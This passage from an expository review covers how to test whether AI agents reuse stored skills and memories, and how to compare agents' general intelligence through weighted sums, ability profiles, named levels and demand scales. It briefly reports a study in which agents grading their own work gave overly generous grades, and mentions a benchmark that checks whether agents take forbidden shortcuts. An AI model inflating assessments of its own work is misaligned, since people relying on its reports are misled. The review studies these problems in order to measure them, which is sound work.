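- *Human-written minus own, 15 points.* The agent can make use of better instructions than it writes for itself. If human-written files had brought no improvement over an empty memory, either the agent can't use such files or the tasks don't require them, and the test would reveal little about its ability to write them.

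With one attempt per task, the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points if we treat the conditions as independent samples. The tester would need more tasks or repeated attempts to be confident that the difference is real. Comparing the results task by task also helps, because it removes much of the variation in difficulty.

Giving agents with and without a memory the same budget can change the conclusion. Suppose using the memory doubles the cost per task. For the same money, the agent with an empty memory could try each task twice. If its attempts were independent and it could tell which one had worked, it would succeed 64% of the time, more than the 55% it achieved with its memory. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent tends to fail the same hard tasks again, so the tester has to measure the success rate over two attempts instead of calculating it. The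 tester should also report the resources used to build each memory, including the hours people spent on the skill files.

Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the closest existing design in *SkillBuffBench* but have not yet published results. They plan to run 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, with no skill files, with files chosen by a person, and with a library that the agent has to search. They will test each condition with memory off and on. When memory is off, every run gets a new workspace and no access to earlier sessions, so that the agent can't use notes from one attempt in the next and the trials stay independent. The design has no condition in which the agent's memory comes from unrelated tasks, and it has only four tasks so far.

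*Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) describes a stricter version of the unrelated-memory condition. The researchers split a skill library into halves that seemed more and less useful for the tasks, then let the agent retrieve the same number of skills from either half. The agent did better with the half that seemed more useful, and the amount of text in the prompt can't explain the difference.

All conditions must also use the same version of the tasks. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the SkillsBench tasks have changed enough that results from different papers are not directly comparable.

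### When a memory misleads

An agent can appear to reuse a skill when it is only copying an old answer. Suppose it once worked out that a product had 412 reviews and saved the number. If the tester repeats the question, a correct answer shows only that the agent can look things up. The tester should first change the data so that the right answer is 397. An agent that saved the query can rerun it and succeed, but one that saved only the number will fail. Li and colleagues guard against copying by rejecting skill files that contain expected outputs or values specific to one task.

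An agent may also retrieve a skill that looks relevant but doesn't apply. *When Not to Imitate* (2026) uses the term "Skill Imitation Trap" for following a stored procedure instead of adapting to the new task. A tester can look for the cause of a failure by giving the agent the right skill file directly. If the agent then succeeds, its search was at fault, and if it still fails, it may be unable to follow the instructions. The benchmark *Skill-Use* (2026) separately scores whether an agent recognizes a skill and whether it carries it out, and also checks whether it resists forbidden shortcuts.

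Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 cases in which an agent failed a task when given one of five kinds of memory, though it had solved the same task in all three runs without memory. They asked a language model to compare the runs and find the cause of each failure.

| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The stored lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was right but did not apply to this task | 41 |
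| The agent misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| The agent overlooked a better lesson | 28 |
| No clear link to the memory | 171 |

Many of the 171 unexplained failures may be due to chance. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. A tester who counts the tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it therefore needs a second run without memory for comparison.

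Wrong lessons are especially harmful because they can spread. An agent may succeed despite a mistaken rule, conclude that the rule works and save it. It then follows the rule on later tasks, and its records of those tasks seem to confirm it. Agents that grade their own work are at particular risk. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on a set of database questions, an agent answered 52.4% correctly without memory, 54.0% with a memory that it graded itself, and 56.9% after the researchers corrected for its overly generous grades.

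Repeated rewriting can also introduce errors, and a test that stops after a few tasks would not detect the resulting decline. Zhong and colleagues had a model revise its skill files over four rounds. Without outside feedback, the success rate rose briefly and then fell sharply, but with hints from a teacher it kept rising. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a memory that became more useful at first but, after many rounds of summarizing, made the agent perform worse than it would have with no memory.

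In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that could keep their raw records did better than those that had to merge them into summaries. Lee and colleagues linked every lesson to the run it came from so the agent could check it. In one case, the lesson was that a household task was finished once an object stood next to a lit lamp, but the original run showed otherwise. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 when it could also consult the records.

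To measure how far errors spread, a tester could plant one false rule in an agent's memory. The tester would then record how many later tasks fail because of it, how many new entries repeat it, and how long the agent takes to remove it.

### Skills in text and skills in weights

Skills stored as text are easier to test than skills stored in weights, because a tester can read a skill file and delete it. Other models can also use the same file. In *OpenSkill* (2026), skill files written by Claude Opus 4.6 helped four weaker models without retraining. However, the weaker models did worse with files from one of the three methods compared than with no files.

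The drawback of text is that the model has to read it each time. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, adding 16 earlier solutions increased the average input from about 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 56,000. A skill in the weights takes up no space in the prompt, and the model doesn't have to find it first. Training is also a one-time cost. If reading skill files adds 2 cents to every task and training the skill into the weights costs $500, training becomes cheaper after 25,000 tasks.

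Training can cause catastrophic forgetting because it changes weights that older skills depend on. Adding a skill file leaves the other files intact, but an agent may still lose a skill in practice if a growing library makes the right file harder to find. GoodAI's test for forgetting therefore remains useful for agents that learn through text.

The four-condition test also works for agents that store skills in their weights. The tester would compare the original model with three copies, one trained on the model's own experience, one on unrelated tasks and one on human-written examples, again at equal cost. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights, and *Continual Learning Exam* kept the weights fixed, so neither benchmark shows which way of storing a skill makes it easier to reuse.

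## Comparing agents when intelligence comes in degrees

The four-condition test compares a model with copies of itself. Developers also want to compare different agents. One agent may do a few things extremely well, another may do many things passably, and a third may do everything badly today but learn twice as fast as the others. A pass mark for "intelligent" reduces these differences to a yes or no, so if all three agents pass, a customer still doesn't know which to choose.

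Bieger and colleagues also reject the alternative of a standard battery of tests for every agent. They call the search for one futile, partly because people test agents for different reasons. A designer looks for weaknesses to fix and a rival for ones to exploit, while a teacher wants to know how training is going and a user whether the agent can do a particular job. No fixed set of tasks suits all these purposes well.

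Agents also have less in common than people do. People who design a test battery for humans can usually assume, for example, that the test-taker wants to answer correctly, although Bieger and colleagues point out that a child left alone with a multiple-choice IQ test may ignore it or tick boxes to make a pretty pattern. An agent's low score may likewise mean that it was pursuing some other goal. Tests are also most informative near the limits of an agent's ability, but the same battery will be too easy for some agents and too hard for others.

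Most importantly, general-purpose agents keep changing, while most proposals since the Turing test measure them at a single moment. Suppose one agent scores 60% every week, and another scores 30% in the first week and gains 10 points a week. The first agent leads for three weeks, they tie in the fourth, and the second leads after that. An agent may also learn from the test itself. If it learns from feedback during a test of 100 questions, it has more experience by the last question than it had at the first, so its average score doesn't measure its ability at either point. A tester can give each question to a fresh copy of the agent to measure its level, then let one copy work through all the questions to measure how fast it learns.

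Two agents with the same score can differ in how they cope with difficult conditions. Bieger and colleagues suggest adding more and more noise to an agent's inputs and plotting how its performance falls. An agent that gets gradually worse is easier to trust than one that suddenly breaks down.

They want testers to use a task theory and a matching theory of tests to build the right test for each question and agent, instead of relying on a battery. But if every laboratory builds its own tests, nobody can compare the results. Other researchers have therefore looked for a common measure, which means deciding how to combine an agent's results on different tasks.

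### How the weights can decide the winner

Suppose agents A and B take three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Plain average | Average if task 3 counts for half | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

A leads on the plain average, which gives each task a third of the weight, but B leads if task 3 gets more than 37.5%. B also leads on the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores. A's zero on task 3 makes its geometric mean zero, however good its scores on the first two tasks are.

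The right choice depends on what the agents are for. A is more useful if the tasks are separate jobs and a person can take over the third, but it is useless if an agent has to complete all three to deliver anything.

A plain average still involves this choice. If the tester splits task 3 into two similar tasks, the plain average of the four gives that ability half the weight, and B wins. Bieger and colleagues therefore accept an average across tasks only if the tester puts the scores on a common scale and corrects for the size and complexity of each task. The scale can also affect the comparison. If task 3 consists of true-or-false questions and A left them all blank, B may have earned its 0.5 by guessing, and correcting for guessing removes its lead.

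### One weighted sum over all environments

Legg and Hutter's formula fixes the weights in advance, for every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10 bits.

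The formula combines level, range and speed of learning in one number. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to find out, and any reward it misses in the meantime lowers its score. The formula doesn't refer to people, so it also applies to agents that are nothing like us. Since it covers infinitely many environments, developers can't prepare an agent by giving it the answers.

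But no program can find K for every environment, so a tester has to pick a sample of environments and estimate their complexity. Small errors in these estimates can change the result. If tasks 1 and 2 each need a 10-bit program and task 3 needs only 9 bits, task 3 counts for half of the total, and B overtakes A. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so switching languages could easily change it by more than one bit.

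In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) raise a different objection. They define intelligence as the greatest capacity to achieve a *novel* goal, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition does not require goals to be new to the agent. In a proper test of intelligence, they say, the person has never seen the tasks and ideally doesn't know what kind of questions to expect. They conclude that current AI systems, whose developers train them on material similar to the tests, have shown achievement or expertise more than intelligence.

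### A profile of human abilities

Tests of human intelligence come with a ready-made list of abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use ten areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of test results. Each area is worth 10 points. The latest version of the paper gives these scores:

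| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

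Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists no later models, so we cannot infer from these figures how models from late 2026 would perform.

The profile is much more useful than the total. It shows that GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and that neither model could store new memories. The tests are also simple for people, so they are well suited to exposing basic gaps that a model's success on difficult exams would hide.

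Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total can mislead, because an AI could score 90 points with no long-term memory and so have a kind of amnesia. They chose equal weights to reward breadth but accept that other weights would be reasonable. If storing memories counted for half the total, GPT-5 would score 32%. If the total were a geometric mean, both models would score zero.

Categories that describe differences between people may also be unsuited to machines. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) treats working memory and processing speed as not very informative for AI systems, yet these two areas make up a fifth of the AGI score. Without them, GPT-5 would score 62.5%.

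Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a different list of ten abilities for Google DeepMind. It includes attention, planning and self-control, and knowledge of one's own thinking, but leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware. They would give the same secret tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, then report what percentage of the adults a system beats on each ability. They have published only made-up profiles so far, and they see large gaps in the available tests, including tests of learning.

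The two groups also disagree about memory outside the model, such as the notes and skill files that agents keep. Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long prompts and document searches as workarounds that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They concede that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. An agent that looks up its own notes may get no credit for remembering under the first rule and full credit under the second, so two laboratories testing the same agent have to agree on a rule before they compare profiles.

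### Named levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems into levels by how well they perform compared with people. At each level, a system is *narrow* if it handles a clearly defined set of tasks, or *general* if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper's ratings of example systems are the researchers' own approximate judgments from 2023.

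| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

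Level 0 is for tools without AI, such as calculators. The revised text calls level 4 "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso".

Levels are easy to discuss, and a government can attach rules to them. They also give people with different definitions of AGI a common scale. For example, Morris and colleagues think that OpenAI's definition, under which AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, fits level 4 best. They grade autonomy separately, because a company can use a very capable system only as a tool.

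The scheme is hard to apply because it doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them a system has to pass. Suppose the scores in our example are percentiles among skilled adults. If an agent has to reach a level on two of the three tasks, A is a general Expert and B is Competent. If it has to reach the level on 90% of the tasks, A is Emerging at best and B is still Competent. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, and they don't set a figure.

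Percentiles also depend on the comparison group. A system that translates better than half of all professional translators would beat nearly everyone in the sample of ordinary adults that Burnell and colleagues propose. Level 5 requires a system to beat the best person alive, but they note that it is hard to tell how uncertain an estimate of a maximum is.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the scheme has only two grades of generality. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels, and that the choice of tests remains tied to the company that wrote them. GoodAI's development stages are even vaguer than these levels.

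### Demands and abilities on the same scale

A score depends on both the agent and the difficulty of the questions. Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues try to separate the two by rating each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. Ratings range from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, using written instructions that describe each level with examples.

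They then measure an agent's ability on the same scale. For each kind of demand, they select the questions on which no other demand is higher, plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The agent's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

A common formula for such a curve is

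P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(a − d)</sup>)

where P is the chance of success, a is the ability, d is the demand, and s determines how steep the curve is. The following predictions use Llama's measured ability of 4.3 and a made-up steepness of 1.5.

| Demand of the question | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 4.3 | 50% |
| 5 | 26% |

Suppose a company has 1,000 new chemistry questions that demand little besides scientific knowledge, and it rates 600 of them at level 3 and 400 at level 5. Before Llama has answered any of them, the curve predicts that it will get about 63% right. With 400 questions at level 3 and 600 at level 5, the prediction would be 51%, although Llama's ability would still be 4.3.

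For example, in Zhou and colleagues' data, Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. Repeating the 699 level 5 questions many times would lower its average to below 40% but would not move the curve.

Most tasks make several demands at once, so Zhou and colleagues compare an agent's whole profile of abilities with a task's whole profile of demands. In one of their examples, the agent has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The agent's average is 2.25 and the task's is 1.25, so comparing averages would suggest that the agent will succeed. Comparing the profiles predicts failure and also explains it, because the task demands 4 of the second ability and the agent has only 2.

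To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program for each model on the 18 ratings and on how easy each question is to guess. On tasks and benchmarks outside the training data, these programs predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the question text.

The ratings can also be used to check tests, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes as one of the two main uses of the rated questions. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks make demands that their designers didn't mention, or lack questions at some levels of the ability they are meant to test. For example, combining ten simple additions into one question makes it harder to get everything right without requiring better arithmetic. The ratings therefore treat the length of a task as a separate demand.

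The method's main weakness is that ratings can't be checked against a true level. Five people who rated a sample of questions largely agreed with one another, and GPT-4o's ratings largely matched their consensus, but all of these ratings could reflect the same mistaken idea of what makes a question hard. The successful predictions are better evidence, because a meaningless scale would not help predict performance on new tasks. The first version also covers only text and has few questions that demand much social or spatial reasoning, so an agent's ability in those areas is uncertain even if its science score is precise.

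### Can testers measure partial progress?

All four approaches assume that an agent can be partly intelligent and that a test can show it. Adams, Goertzel and colleagues (2012) raised a problem for this assumption in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. If the parts of general intelligence work only in combination, an agent with most of them may do hardly better than one with none.

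Suppose a task requires ten abilities, each of which works or fails independently.

| How often each ability works | How often the agent completes the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task requires ten independent abilities, a developer who raises each one from 50% to 80% reliability has made a lot of progress, but the agent still fails about nine times out of ten. Later raising each ability from 90% to 99% is a much smaller improvement, but it looks like a breakthrough because the agent's success rate rises from about 35% to 90%. If the agent completely lacks one ability, improving the other nine has no visible effect.

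Testing each ability separately would solve this problem only if the abilities can be separated. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their tests often involve several areas. Recognizing an image, for example, takes knowledge as well as vision, so a low score in vision may reflect a gap in knowledge. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate each ability, but they also include two combined abilities, problem solving and social cognition, because a system that is good at each ability may not be able to use them together.

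A tester who can't isolate an ability can instead supply the one the agent seems to lack, as Li and colleagues did with human-written skill files. If the agent then completes the task, it probably had the other abilities already. The tester should also give the same help to a much weaker agent. If that agent improves just as much, the help probably accounts for most of the first agent's success.

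Current models are strong evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories but got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so a system can be very good at many things while lacking an ability that people rely on every day. A defender of the argument could reply that these tests don't require long-term memory, whereas a project lasting several weeks does. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that long prompts can replace memory over such periods. Partial progress is therefore easy to see on tasks that need few abilities, but may not show on long projects until the last missing ability is in place.

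### What uneven models do to a comparison

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call models "jagged" when their strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. They convert each test score into the number of standard deviations above or below the human average and limit extreme values, for example to 3 in either direction. The *jaggedness index* is the spread of the results. It is zero if a model has the same converted score on every task, whether that score is above or below the human average.

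| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original grid puzzles | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Average | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

According to these figures, the newer model is both better and more even. But Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 13.2 out of 15 on the contest, so most of the room for improvement was on the puzzles, and the index was likely to fall. A perfect score on both tests would still give an index of about 0.47, because the contest's human average is further below its maximum. The two human groups also differ, because people who enter a mathematics contest are not typical adults. Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method.

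Morris and colleagues hold that a system's weakest abilities determine its level of AGI, however strong its best ones are. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of the levels still rated current systems as Emerging, although they could do expert-level coding tasks that take several hours. The rating may be correct under the rules, but it is a poor guide to what such a system can do. Morris and colleagues also warn that very strong abilities in a few areas could transform society long before a system reaches AGI. Anyone who uses levels to anticipate risks therefore needs to know a system's strongest abilities as well as its weakest.

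Because abilities are uneven, progress on a fixed set of tests is also a poor guide to progress elsewhere. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault and Griffiths, 2026) argues that AI improves fastest where training data and good measures of success are plentiful, and stalls where they are scarce. If this is right, the abilities that researchers already test will tend to be the ones that improve, and any average over existing tests will make models look more general than they are.

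Even within one ability, an average score doesn't show where a model fails. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A user who can't tell these questions apart has to check every answer, so a model that is right 90% of the time may save less work than one that is right 80% of the time but makes predictable errors.

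### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Legg and Hutter's sum is most useful in theory, for asking what it would mean for one agent to be more intelligent than another when neither resembles a person. A developer with a real system could use a weighted sum over a limited set of tasks, as ARC-AGI-3 does with its games. The developer should first check whether the ranking stays the same under reasonable changes to the weights. If it doesn't, as with A and B, reporting the separate scores is better.

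A profile suits developers who are deciding what to work on. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, for example, starts from the areas in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost points and considers how large an advance each would require. Named levels are better for laws and public debate, where people need a short description that everyone understands. Each level should specify the tasks and the share of them that a system has to pass, or two regulators may put the same system at different levels.

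To choose an agent for a new job, it is most helpful to measure the job's demands and each agent's abilities on the same scale, because comparing them predicts how well each agent will do. If the tasks are known and don't change, though, it is simplest to try the agents on a sample of them.

None of the four measures shows directly whether an agent builds on earlier skills, but a tester can check this with ability scales by measuring the agent after every stage of a curriculum. Suppose that over 10,000 steps, one agent's reasoning score rises from 2.0 to 3.0 and another's rises from 3.0 to 3.2. The second agent is still more able. The first has improved more, but that doesn't prove it learns faster, since getting from 2 to 3 may be easier than getting from 3 to 4. The tester should compare how long each agent takes to get from 3.0 to 3.2, and use baseline agents to find how much of the difference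 comes from earlier training.
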